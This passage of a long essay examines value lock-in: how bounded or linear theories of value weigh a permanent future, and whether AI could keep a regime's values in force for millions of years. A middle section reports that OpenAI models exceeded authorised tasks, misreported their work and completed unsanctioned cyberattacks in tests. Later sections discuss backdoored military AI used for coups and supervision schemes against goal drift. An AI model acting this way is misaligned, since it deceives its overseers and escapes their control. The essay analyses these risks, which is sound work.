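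Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the difference with a choice between 10 units of good with 1 of bad, and 5 units of good with none. Suppose one unit is the most good, or the most bad, that one star system can produce. Let n units of good have a value of n/(n + 1), and n units of bad a value of −n/(n + 1). A perfect society in one star system then has a value of 1/2, halfway to the upper limit of 1. The table also includes two futures that fill all 10^22 star systems.

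| Future | Joint aggregation | Separate aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 good systems, none bad | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 10 good systems, 1 bad | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| 10^22 systems, 1 of them bad | 1.00 | just under 0.50 |
| 10^22 systems, 1% of them bad | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Under separate aggregation, the curve for goods is flat once a civilisation is large, so more good adds almost nothing. But the first bad star system falls on the steepest part of the curve for bads, so one bad system in 10^22 is enough to stop a future from being mostly great. One part in 10^22 of the world's wealth, which Moorhouse and MacAskill put at $400 trillion, is about four millionths of a cent.

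The test becomes even harder if badness has no limit, which many people find more plausible. If each bad star system subtracted 1, a single bad system would cancel all the good that the rest of the universe could contain, and two would make the future worse than extinction.

This kind of view may favour permanence even though it is concave. If many groups share the stars and remain free to change their values, at least one of them will almost certainly do something terrible. Someone who aggregates goods and bads separately might want a permanent, universal ban on the worst things, and care much less about what else people do with their freedom.

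Joint aggregation with a low limit is easygoing, since a future can contain many bads and still come close to the limit. But it has an odd consequence, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call scale tipping. Suppose a million galaxies of bads exactly cancel out some larger number of galaxies of goods, so that the future is no better or worse than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around one star would then make the whole future mostly great. One way to avoid this is to multiply average welfare by a concave function of population size, since one more happy star system would barely change either factor.

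Very bad futures cause trouble for joint aggregation whether or not value has a lower limit. If it does, adding suffering to a world already near that limit can barely lower its value. It could then be right to accept an even chance of adding an arbitrarily large amount of suffering in return for an even chance of enough good to make up for the suffering already there. If there is no lower limit, even a small chance of a terrible future can make extinction look better than survival, as noted earlier.

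### What a limit on value costs

Bounded views also have problems that don't depend on how they combine goods and bads. Beckstead and Thomas suppose that 10 billion extra years of happy life would bring someone very close to the limit. One coin toss gives those 10 billion years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another gives 10^80 years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. On a bounded view, the first toss can be better, because the years beyond the first 10 billion add so little value that the extra second of misery outweighs them.

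They also object that a limit on the value of the whole universe makes our choices depend on remote places. If we could greatly improve the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty, it would be strange to call this trivial because many good things had happened in distant galaxies long ago. Valuing only the difference humanity makes avoids this objection.

But *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) shows that aversion to risk in the difference one makes conflicts with wanting the world to be better. In a version of one of the paper's examples, a fair coin decides how good the world will be. If the agent does nothing, the world's value is 10 for heads and 0 for tails. With option A the values are 20 and 10, and with option B they are 10 and 25. B is better for the world, because it gives an even chance of 10 or 25 instead of 10 or 20.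 But A makes a difference of 10 however the coin lands, while B makes a difference of either 0 or 25. Someone who values a difference at its square root gets an expected value of 3.2 from A and 2.5 from B, and so chooses A even though it is worse for the world.

This choice violates stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of goodness and a higher chance of reaching some level. Greaves and colleagues consider following this principle a minimum requirement for benevolence.

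Several cautious agents can also do worse together than if they had all taken risks. In another example, two people each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives but causes a small harm, and a risky one, which saves either no lives or four. The risky projects are linked so that exactly one of them will succeed. If both people choose the risky project, together they are certain to save four lives. But if each dislikes risk in their own contribution, they both choose the safe project, which saves the same four lives but causes two small harms. Civilisations in different galaxies could make the same mistake if each cared only about its own contribution.

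### Defences of easygoing views

*Better difference-making views* defends a revised version of the approach that Greaves and colleagues criticise. One revision is to sort each option's outcomes from worst to best and compare them in that order, so it no longer matters which side of the coin produces which outcome. In the coin example, doing nothing gives 0 and 10, A gives 10 and 20, and B gives 10 and 25. A then improves on doing nothing by 10 and 10, and B by 10 and 15, so the revised approach correctly favours B.

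Another revision is to stop treating inaction as the baseline. Most of the revised views have the drawback that the ranking of two options can depend on whether a third is available. They could also support risky bets on the long-term future even more strongly than a risk-neutral view does. If so, they would be of little use to someone who wanted a limit on value as a reason for caution.

A more radical way to defend the belief that common-sense utopia is good enough is to give up formal decision theory. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), written in response to Beckstead and Thomas, argues that people can reasonably set the theory aside when it leads to paradox or bad results, as it does when values are huge. But someone who does this would lack consistent comparisons between gambles, and so would have no value function and no break-even probability for lock-in.

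The main argument against easygoing views is that each of them has implausible implications. This is less persuasive because linear views have them too, leading to fanaticism and the St Petersburg problem. Beckstead and Thomas find all the available positions "deeply unpalatable". Moorhouse and MacAskill make a good case that easygoing views are few and awkward, but this doesn't show that they are false.

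### Why a low threshold can still be hard to reach

If a view is fussy, the open future is probably only a small fraction as valuable as the best future, which lowers the break-even probability for lock-in. But fussiness also makes any particular set of values less likely to be near-optimal.

Future people would have to settle many questions on which reasonable views conflict. Digital minds can multiply quickly, so giving them full voting rights may soon let them control most of society, but denying them rights may mean mistreating most of the beings that exist. If only conscious experience matters, a universe of people leading rich and varied lives might waste resources that could have supported far more bliss, but if knowledge, friendship and autonomy also matter, a universe of blissful machines might be nearly worthless. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that often no option guarantees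 a great outcome on most reasonable views.

They model the value of the future as a product of several factors, so one bad score can ruin an otherwise excellent future. In their example, the scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.021.

Suppose a future's value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average product is about 0.03, and the 99.9th percentile is 0.48. Only about 1.6% of futures reach half of that. Moorhouse and MacAskill's formal definition of a best feasible future uses the 99.99th percentile, which is 0.64 in this model. Only 0.6% of futures reach half of that.

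Now suppose that lock-in leads to either a best feasible future or extinction, while the open future is a random draw from this model. Under the linear view, the break-even probability is the average product divided by 0.64, or about 5%. If success depends on getting five independent questions right, a 5% chance overall requires a 55% chance on each one, which is demanding for deep moral questions. Someone whose values were no better than a random draw would have only a 0.6% chance of even a mostly-great future. Under the exponential function from the earlier cases, the break-even probability is about 37%, which requires an 82% chance on each question.

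These results depend heavily on the factors being independent. If a wise society tends to get everything right and a foolish one everything wrong, a future that scores well on one factor will usually score well on the others. In the extreme case where all five factors always have the same score, about 13% of futures are mostly great instead of 0.6%, and the average product rises from 0.03 to 0.17. The model also assumes that nobody deliberately aims for the best outcome, so it leaves out the possibility that people's moral views will converge.

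### Choosing when unsure which view is right

Most people are uncertain whether value is linear or bounded, so they need a way to weigh the two possibilities. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider someone who gives equal credence to the three kinds of view compared earlier: those with no limits on value, those with upper and lower limits, and those with only an upper limit. Common-sense utopia has a value of 0.0001 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on the other two. The worst feasible future has a value of −10,000 on the view with only an upper limit and −1 on the others.

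This person must choose between the cautious and ambitious options from the earlier example, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call safety-focused and upside-focused. The safety-focused option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, while the upside-focused one has a 70% chance of eutopia but a 10% chance of dystopia. Eutopia means any future with more than 90% of the value of a best feasible one, but the calculations below again set its value to 1 and treat dystopia as the worst feasible future.

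Averaging the three views' values as they stand gives the safety-focused option a score of 0.53 and the upside-focused option about −333, almost entirely because dystopia is so bad on the view with no lower limit. This method sets extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 on every view, which assumes that the gap between them matters equally on all three. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this assumption with an example from astronomy. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the part of the universe we can affect is more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, that discovery would have cut the weight of the unbounded view to less than a billionth of what it had been in choices between options of fixed size. It seems absurd that discovering a larger universe should make unbounded value almost irrelevant.

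Normalising by variance instead gives each view the same typical spread of value across possible outcomes, which is meant to stop any view from having higher stakes than the others in general. The two options then score similarly, with the safety-focused one slightly ahead.

A pairwise method looks for something that two views have in common. The unbounded view and the view with only an upper limit both treat badness as linear, so a natural assumption is that they agree on how bad the worst feasible future is. Multiplying all the unbounded view's values by 10,000 puts that future at −10,000 on both views. The two bounded views agree on the value of good futures, so they need no adjustment. With these sample values, the upside-focused option scores about 1,667 and the safety-focused one 167. The upside-focused option would still score higher if its entire 30% chance of failure were a chance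 of dystopia.

Moorhouse and MacAskill are wary of drawing strong conclusions from such comparisons. But they note that, under both of the methods they find most plausible, the gap between extinction and a best feasible future is larger on the unbounded view than on either bounded one. Unbounded views should therefore have the most influence on choices among options that are all better than extinction. They also mention a possible reply, which is that someone who didn't yet know what the universe was like might want unbounded views to have most of their influence in worlds where people could create far more value than in ours. Those views would then have very little influence here.

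Beckstead and Thomas reach a stronger conclusion from weaker assumptions. Suppose a person's preferences and every moral theory they find possible follow expected utility theory, and the person accepts any ranking on which all those theories agree. Their overall utility function must then be a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions. If even one of these has no upper limit, neither does the sum, so the slightest credence in an unbounded theory makes the person reckless. They could avoid this by acting only on the theory they find most likely, but they would then have to ignore every other theory, however high the stakes.

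The result concerns payoffs that can grow without limit, whereas the achievement level can't go much above 1. Within that range, a weighted sum of linear and bounded value can be strongly concave if the linear part has a small weight, and almost straight if it has a large one. Someone who gives equal credence to linear and bounded value may therefore be cautious about lock-in under one normalisation, but under another treat it almost exactly as a committed linear thinker would.

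## How AI could keep a set of values in force for millions of years

The break-even probabilities so far rest on the assumption that lock-in is permanent. A lock-in that wore off after three centuries, whether good or bad, would determine little of a future that could last for millions of years. *AGI and Lock-in* contains the most detailed case that AI could make values last. An institution would have to store its values without loss, get AI systems to act on them, keep those systems from drifting, and survive disasters and enemies. Finnveden and colleagues argue that all of this is feasible for people who have AGI and are willing to devote resources to stability, but they say much less about whether anyone will try.

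### Why past regimes did not last

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their native allies destroyed it. A million-year regime is impossible if political power is unstable by nature, but the historical record is a poor guide if regimes fall for reasons that technology can remove.

The economist Bryan Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, asked whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by luck. In extracts he posted on the economics website Econlib (2005), he argues that "succession is the key to longevity". The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives. Caplan thinks much of this change comes from contact with the outside world. Rising officials can see that people in freer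 countries are richer and happier, and they lose faith in their own system. The regime could isolate them, but it would then fall dangerously behind its rivals.

Myron Rush, in *The Khrushchev Succession Problem*, described a similar weakness in personal dictatorships, which go from stable rule to a succession crisis that ends in either a settlement or the collapse of the system. In *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, on his blog Bet On It, Caplan argues that revolutions bring bloodthirsty true believers to power, whereas an established regime attracts cautious opportunists, so later dictators tend to be milder than the founders. If he is right, a technology that kept the founders' values in force would remove one of the main ways terrible regimes have improved.

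Ageing may matter less than this suggests. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that, without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. This is compatible with Caplan's view, since most dictators could lose power long before old age while the few who die in office, like Stalin and Mao, leave successors who change course. But it suggests that longer lives alone would achieve little. Attempts to extend them have also gone badly. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions in state funds on longevity research that reportedly produced a yogurt drink. Inheritance has worked better for North Korea's Kim family, which has kept power for more than 75 years. An AI system that kept pursuing a dead ruler's goals would be a more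 thorough solution, because it would never need a successor.

AI could also remove the threat of revolt. Coups and revolutions usually need soldiers or police to join in or stand aside, and an army and police force of loyal AI systems would do neither. To overthrow a regime with such forces, the population would need to be roughly as powerful as the regime.

New technology has changed values too. Farming gathered people in large groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such changes would end at technological maturity, when no major inventions remain to be made. They might stop mattering earlier if one faction were so far ahead that it could adopt any invention before its rivals could benefit from it. Even then, an invention could make people want a different government. An institution that wanted to keep power, obey its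 population and leave people's beliefs alone would then have to give up one of those aims.

Foreign intervention is the cause of change that AI does least to remove. Isolated Japan had almost completely suppressed the use of guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853, after which the government rearmed. Advanced AI would give every power better weapons, so it would end this kind of pressure only if the world became unified or defence became much easier than attack. Caplan therefore sees world government as the great political danger. He reported on Econlib (2008) that he had given a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand. A thousand years is far longer than any totalitarian state has lasted, but only a thousandth of the shortest period that Finnveden and colleagues consider.

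### Storing values without loss

Written values can outlive their authors, but a text covers only what its authors thought to write down. We can't ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma created by a new technology. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing values in minds that can answer questions. One option is whole-brain emulation, a software copy of a human brain detailed enough to think as the original did. If that proves too hard, the people whose values are being preserved could spend a long time discussing edge cases with an AGI and give it a large store of data about themselves, which it could use to predict their opinions. The method would work for most values, but not for those under which making them permanent is wrong.

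Digital minds have the advantage that their keepers can repair damage exactly. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a majority of three copies will be wrong about three times in 10,000, a majority of five about once in 100,000, and a majority of eleven about four times in ten billion. Error-correcting codes are more efficient. They add redundant data in a pattern that reveals where the errors are. By a theorem in information theory, a fixed proportion of extra data is enough to make the chance of error as small as one likes, provided the message is long enough.

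Errors can also build up while a mind is running. The simplest remedy is to perform each operation on several machines and pass on the most common answer. The chance of an error in any one operation then falls exponentially with the number of machines. In a computation of w operations, the chance of at least one error is at most w times the chance for a single operation. To keep the overall chance steady as w grows, designers have to reduce the chance of error per operation in proportion to 1/w, which takes a number of machines that grows only with log w. The corrected computation therefore needs about w log w operations instead of w. Going from a trillion operations to a trillion trillion would only double the number of machines for each operation.

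These methods assume that errors are independent and that the data are discrete, like the ones and zeros in today's computers. A meteor that hits a data centre violates the first assumption because it destroys every copy inside at once, and no error-correcting code can repair that. If there are also copies in many other places, whoever notices the damage can use them to replace what was lost. Only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could then wipe out the values. This is the most secure part of the argument because it relies mainly on mathematics and existing engineering.

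### Getting AI systems to act on the values

A perfectly preserved constitution does not help its founders if the AI systems that run the institution pursue other goals. Getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intended is the alignment problem, and nobody has solved it.

Lock-in would need only a limited solution to the alignment problem. Under the definition in *AGI and Lock-in*, an aligned system must pursue its goal about as well as a very capable and motivated human would, and its mistakes must be accidents. It can make poor decisions as long as it never tries to undermine the institution, because backups can make up for accidents but may not survive sustained sabotage. The goal doesn't have to be good. The institution could also use slow, expensive methods that a company in a race would reject, and refuse to build any AI it couldn't check.

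Finnveden and colleagues expect that AI will eventually be easier to rely on than people. Designers could leave out human desires for survival, status or sex, test a system in many simulated crises, and inspect its internal workings. Emulated humans are a possible fallback, since a copy of a founder already shares the founder's goals. But each copy would want its own happiness, so the copies might come into conflict, and their values could drift as human values do. If alignment fails and people keep building more capable AI anyway, the likely result is a world controlled by misaligned AI, which would stop the founders' lock-in without restoring an open future.

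Current systems do not reliably meet even the limited standard. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back and sometimes misreported what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes it as more capable at complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. The two changes may be connected. The model was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up when a task gets hard, and Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised action.

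The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar problem in an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned cyberattack in 29.2% of the institute's simulation runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which went through fewer tests. GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and took it anyway. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have acted differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation.

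These tests bear on whether designers can instil a simple restriction and carry it over from one version to the next, and the evidence is discouraging because the newer models did worse. The tests did not measure drift, in which a model starts out with the intended values and then loses them. An exact copy of GPT-6 Astra would have the same dispositions in a thousand years as it has today.

It is weaker evidence about what a patient institution could do with better technology. OpenAI wanted a product that pushes through obstacles, and wanted it by October. An institution that cared mainly about stability could keep using an older model that had passed its tests. OpenAI also caught the fault before release, through the kind of testing that Finnveden and colleagues rely on, although tests can miss faults nobody thought to look for.

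OpenAI has written that the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The company plans to look for the root cause of the fault and retrain the same base model with rewards for correct behaviour. If the next version stays within its limits, designers will have repaired one such fault, but nobody will know whether the repair would last through a century of unfamiliar situations.

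### Keeping the values from drifting

Careful storage would be enough to keep an AI system's goals fixed if they were separate from everything else it knew. But human values consist of many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought that change with experience, and AGI's values might be similar. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore considers how an institution could stay stable even if some of its AI systems changed their goals.

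The simplest method is to reload the original AGI for important decisions, as in MacAskill's example of the constitution. The reloaded system will not have drifted, but somebody has to brief it, and the briefing could sway it. The institution could therefore load many copies, give each one the evidence in a different order, let some of them criticise the briefings and have them all discuss the answer. For routine work, it could often reset each system to a tested state. Research is harder because a reset would erase the knowledge it requires, so copies that had spent much less time on the subject would have to approve each new design. They might not understand every decision, but they could block a catastrophic one.

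Majority votes can correct random drift. If each of eleven copies has an independent 1% chance of changing its goals, the chance that most of them change is about four in ten billion, the same as for stored data. But identical minds may well fail together. If there is a 1% chance that a certain argument would convert every copy that heard it, running a thousand copies instead of one does not reduce that risk.

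Supervisors that haven't heard the argument offer some protection, because they could read a fair summary of the other system's plans and check whether those plans break a rule the supervisors would never have wanted broken. It would also be a warning sign if many systems got the same facts in different orders and reached different verdicts. Human institutions already function with staff whose goals are very different from their own, and an institution that began with well-aligned systems would have an easier job.

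The checks depend on good tests. A supervisor as capable as the system under test should be able to spot flaws in the test and recognise a harmful action. But some situations would be too long or too expensive to simulate. For those, the institution would need either constant supervision or tools for reading a system's goals from its internal computations. Nobody knows how readable future systems will be. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution would more likely than not succeed if it chose its AI partly for readability and spent heavily on the analysis.

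A harder problem arises when the concepts in a goal no longer clearly apply to the world. Suppose an institution set up to ensure democratic decision-making encounters digital minds that can copy themselves a million times before an election. Its original AGI has to decide whether each copy is a person with a vote. The stored values haven't changed, but the institution's future now depends on a question its founders never answered. Emulations of the founders might disagree, or their answers might depend on how the question was worded. Consulting many copies of the emulations would reduce this arbitrariness but, as Finnveden and colleagues accept, might not remove it. The result could still be a lock-in if all the likely answers fell within a narrow range, but it might not be the future the founders had in mind when they judged their values near-optimal.

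A cautious institution could avoid hard questions. When its AI systems disagreed about a dilemma, it could choose a mediocre but safe answer, and it could use simple AI to recognise troublesome arguments and hide them. It could also ban philosophy, so that even an incoherent set of values might last because nobody would be allowed to examine it. In the extreme case, it would also halt technological development, which would prevent almost every situation that the founders had not foreseen.

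These measures make permanence more credible but also change its value. A civilisation that stopped developing before it could leave Earth would never use more than a tiny fraction of the resources it could have reached. If value is linear in resources, this would forfeit nearly all the value of a successful lock-in, but if value is bounded with a low limit, a happy society on one planet might still come close to the best outcome. People with linear values therefore need a lock-in that survives continued growth and discovery, where drift is hardest to rule out.

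Moral progress could also undermine the claim that many different values could be stable. Institutions that think hard about ethics might all come to similar conclusions, either because there are moral facts to discover or because of Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds, the idea that agents who reason alike in distant parts of a vast universe have reason to act on a compromise between their values. Finnveden and colleagues concede that their claim would then hold only for institutions that refused to pursue some philosophical questions. If the shared conclusions were also correct, a mistaken lock-in could last only by suppressing inquiry, and people choosing what to lock in could greatly improve their odds by insisting on freedom to investigate.

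### Surviving disasters

Ord estimated the risk that a natural disaster will cause human extinction or permanent collapse at about one in 10,000 per century. At that rate, a civilisation would have a 37% chance of surviving for a million years and less than one chance in 20,000 of surviving for ten million. To have a 90% chance of lasting ten million years, it would need a risk per century about a hundred times lower.

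AI could plausibly help a set of values survive disasters that threaten humanity. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are dangerous mainly because their dust can block sunlight for years and kill the plants that people and animals depend on. Machines with nuclear power or enough stored energy could wait for the sky to clear. Diseases would not affect them. Computer viruses might, but error correction would prevent most random copying mistakes of the kind that let biological viruses evolve. A much larger impact could melt the Earth's surface, but such impacts are extremely rare, and a wealthy civilisation could probably detect and deflect the object.

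Changes in the Sun will probably end complex life on Earth within one or two billion years, and the Earth will be gone in seven or eight billion. An institution that wanted only to survive could move to a few neighbouring solar systems, where messages between colonies would take years but still arrive. If it spread across many galaxies, its most distant parts would lose contact, but each colony could still keep an exact copy of the original values and an agreed procedure for settling differences if two colonies met again.

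### Holding off opponents

Unlike natural disasters, rebels adapt to an institution's defences. *AGI and Lock-in* starts by assuming a dominant institution whose AI systems could produce its energy, run its factories and command its army. A strike by the population could not bring it down. Opponents would have to act against it directly, and the institution would have the resources to watch for this.

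Finnveden and colleagues consider the extreme case of one AI system watching each person. They estimate that in 2022, about $10 an hour would rent enough computing power to match or exceed a human brain. That comes to about $88,000 per person per year, or $700 trillion for eight billion people, which is more than all the wealth in the world. But the price of computation has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. The annual bill would be about $19 trillion after two decades at the slowest rate, or about $2 trillion after one decade at the fastest. Chips are approaching some physical limits, so the trend may not continue, but AGI might make the world far richer.

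The institution would have to stop people from building very destructive weapons or rival armies, and from leaving for parts of space it didn't control, but it probably wouldn't need to watch everyone to do so. It might have little reason to censor ideas, since arguments that persuaded the population would not weaken an army of loyal machines. It could even hold elections and obey the results, because preventing revolution does not require ignoring voters. Ord notes that technology such as the internet and encrypted messages can help rebels too. These tools have worked against regimes that depend on human supporters, but they would help less against one that did not.

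Evolution is a strong objection to permanent rule by a human dynasty, but a much weaker one to permanent rule by AI. A million years is about 40,000 human generations, and over that time people would evolve to be better at resisting or subverting their rulers. A ruling family would also change, through random inheritance and unwise marriages. An AI can copy itself without mutation and return to an earlier state whenever it changes. Its subjects might evolve greater cunning, but the AI would have a great deal of time to notice and could control far more minds than they could.

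Finnveden and colleagues worry more about cyberattack than about other forms of rebellion. If the same software ran everywhere, a single flaw could affect every site at once, however far apart they were. A decentralised world might suffer less from the same flaw. The institution could run several independent designs, but these might interpret its values slightly differently, so it would need a reliable way to settle their disagreements. Measures against attack can therefore conflict with measures against drift, and there is no obvious way to tell how serious the conflict would be.

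All of this assumes that somebody has become dominant. Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, calls lock-in one of the weakest points in his series of essays about the importance of this century, and describes his earlier treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". He expects advanced technology to remove many causes of change, including ageing, the turnover of generations, natural events and governments' limited ability to see what is going on. He also thinks governments may lose interest in reform once there is little left to improve. But he doubts technology will end military competition. Two societies with perfect internal control could still attack each other, or bargain under the threat of attack, and so keep changing.

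Karnofsky sees several ways this competition might stop. A country that developed powerful AI a few months before its rivals might gain the equivalent of several centuries of progress and take control. The major powers might divide up the galaxy and commit to respecting the borders. Space settlements might be so easy to defend that nobody would bother to attack them. He is far from confident that any of these will happen.

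His doubt narrows the conclusion of the feasibility argument but does not refute it. *AGI and Lock-in* shows at most that a group with most of the world's economic and military power could make its values last, not that any power could do so alone. If several powers remain and none can easily defend its territory, competition may shape their values instead.

Even an institution that controlled all of Earth could face competition from alien civilisations, which might be at least as powerful as ours when we first met them. The best models that Finnveden and colleagues know of suggest that any such meeting is probably billions of years away. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will make it impossible to travel beyond a few dozen nearby galaxies. An institution that controlled those galaxies by then would never meet an outsider again.

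### How long a lock-in could last

Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about storage and defence solid, and are somewhat less certain about alignment and drift. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they admit that they cannot identify and rule out every source of drift. They are most confident that stability could last for millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could survive that long without growth or new technology. Leaving aliens aside, they think a trillion-year society is more likely than not to be possible, and they regard a probability of at least 20% as fairly robust.

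For a 90% chance of lasting a million years, an institution's chance of failure must be no more than about one in ten million per year. For an even chance of lasting a trillion years, the yearly chance must be no more than about one in 1.4 trillion. No experience with governments or software could confirm rates this low, so the case for permanence depends on finding every important cause of failure and showing that AI could remove it. A single overlooked cause with a one-in-a-million chance per year would end most lock-ins within a million years. The claim that AI could keep values in force for many thousands of years is much easier to accept.

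Doubts about whether a lock-in would last don't necessarily change how probable good values must be for lock-in to be worth the risk. Suppose a lock-in might break down early, with the same probability whether its values are good or bad, and that the world would then get the open future it would otherwise have had. The chance of breakdown reduces the expected gain and the expected loss in the same proportion, so the break-even probability stays the same.

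The break-even probability rises if bad regimes leave lasting damage. An older version of 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* includes a passage in which Ord argues that a dystopia can be an existential catastrophe without lasting for millions of years, if humanity is much more likely to collapse than to recover its potential when the dystopia ends. In the earlier example, near-optimal lock-in was worth 0.9, mistaken lock-in 0.01 and the open future 0.2, so the break-even probability on the linear view was 21%. Now suppose that half of all lock-ins break down early, and that a good one then gives way to an open future worth 0.2 while a bad one leaves ruins worth 0.01. The break-even probability rises to 35%, because the breakdowns halve the expected gain from a good lock-in but don't reduce the expected loss from a bad one.

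## How a lock-in could begin, and how likely it is this century

Even if AI can keep values in force for millions of years, someone still has to want that, gain the power to do it, and defeat or reach an agreement with everyone who wants something else. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that several events fairly likely in our lifetimes could affect how good civilisation is for as long as it lasts. He expects many of them to come within years or decades of each other, because he thinks AGI will lead to many new technologies very quickly.

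### Concentrated power and AI-enabled coups

The loyal machines that would protect a regime from a coup could also carry one out. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks the danger rises sharply once AI and robots can fully replace soldiers and officials, because until then a leader still depends on people's cooperation. He explains this in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a repeat of the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025).

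Davidson describes three kinds of coup. A head of state could insist on a robot army that obeys him personally, which Davidson thinks American law may not clearly forbid. A company could build military AI that has a hidden loyalty and behaves normally until somebody triggers it. Or a small group could keep for itself AI far more capable than anyone else's, and use it to plan strategy, write propaganda and design weapons.

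Power can also shift without a coup. Venezuela was a fairly healthy democracy in the 1970s and became authoritarian over several decades, as its leader removed one check after another. AI could speed this up by replacing officials who resist. It is already useful for surveillance, and *From Democracies to Autocracies*, a 2026 paper on AI and authoritarian rule, describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of watching people on a mass scale.

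At first, a coup determines only who rules one country. Rose Hadshar points out in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* that no single institution makes all the important decisions today, so a usurper might still be a long way from controlling the future. One way a usurper could gain that control is for their country to outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose a country produces a quarter of world output and grows by 30% a year, while the rest of the world grows by 3%. It would produce 99% of world output after about 25 years, provided nobody caught up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists other ways to turn a temporary lead into a permanent one, such as filing patents on a huge scale or shaping international regulation.

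Democratic institutions might survive in form. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar imagines elections won by the candidate who offers the best handouts, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. Governments would have less reason to resist the oligarchs if most tax revenue came from AI companies instead of workers.

A rival could still overthrow whoever first took power, but that would only change whose values were in force, and the rival would have the same means of making them last. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns that a country that won the race to superintelligence might be internally unstable, because anyone who gained control of the AI could stage a "snap coup". An engineer might gain that control by hiding a backdoor in the system.

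MacAskill accepts that a dictator could also give up power or reflect and change course, but he thinks serious reflection is less likely when nobody can make a ruler answer opposing arguments. In a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he favored a coalition of democracies building superintelligence together over any single actor building it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rightly argues that to show disempowerment would be permanent, one must explain why the available ways of correcting it would fail, not just how power would become concentrated. AI loyal to a new regime could defeat strikes and mutinies but not necessarily foreign powers, so a national coup becomes a lock-in only if the regime also becomes dominant or can hold its territory indefinitely.

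### Global institutions and enforced compromises

Lock-in could also begin with an agreement. A world government, even a democratic one, would have no outside competitors pushing it to change. If it gave an AI system a constitution to enforce, the rules for making decisions might become fixed while many decisions stayed open.

Finnveden and colleagues think that getting different parties to agree is a much larger obstacle to stability than the resources stability would require. Part of the difficulty is a commitment problem. Suppose two powers have an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the resources they both want. Each can expect 40% of the resources from fighting, so both would prefer an equal split. But if one of them expects to be certain of winning in ten years, it could then break the agreement and take 80%. The other can foresee this and may fight now.

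AI could solve the problem by acting as a commitment device, which makes a promise impossible to break or not worth breaking. The two powers could jointly design AI systems to uphold the split and give those systems enough military power to enforce it. MacAskill adds that each side would need to verify that every military and police AI in both countries was aligned with the treaty. That would require reading an AI's goals from its neural network much better than anyone can today. Each side would also need confidence that the other had no hidden army.

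An AI-enforced treaty can fix the terms of a compromise without requiring anyone to win. Whether the parties can change those terms later depends on what the treaty says. MacAskill notes that some of these treaties would benefit both sides without lasting forever, so the parties could include an expiry date or an amendment procedure. Without either, a flaw in the AI or a successful attack on it might be the only way out.

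### Long-lived rulers and designed successors

Death has limited how long any ruler's values stay in force. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training an AGI to imitate him closely, and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Without outside interference, such a regime could last indefinitely.

An immortal ruler might still change. Someone who lives for a thousand years has far more time than Stalin had to grow bored, make peace or be persuaded. But advanced technology might also let people edit their own beliefs and preferences precisely. A religious zealot could choose to be certain of his faith whatever the evidence, and a party member could prove her loyalty by making it irrevocable. MacAskill suspects that ordinary people might also come under pressure to make themselves incapable of holding views their community finds abhorrent.

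Someone who chooses to want to obey a particular teacher, and also to want to keep that desire, will have no wish to reverse either choice. If a long-lived ruler made such choices, they would remove the main way his values might have changed. This matters for the long-term future only if such people hold power for a very long time.

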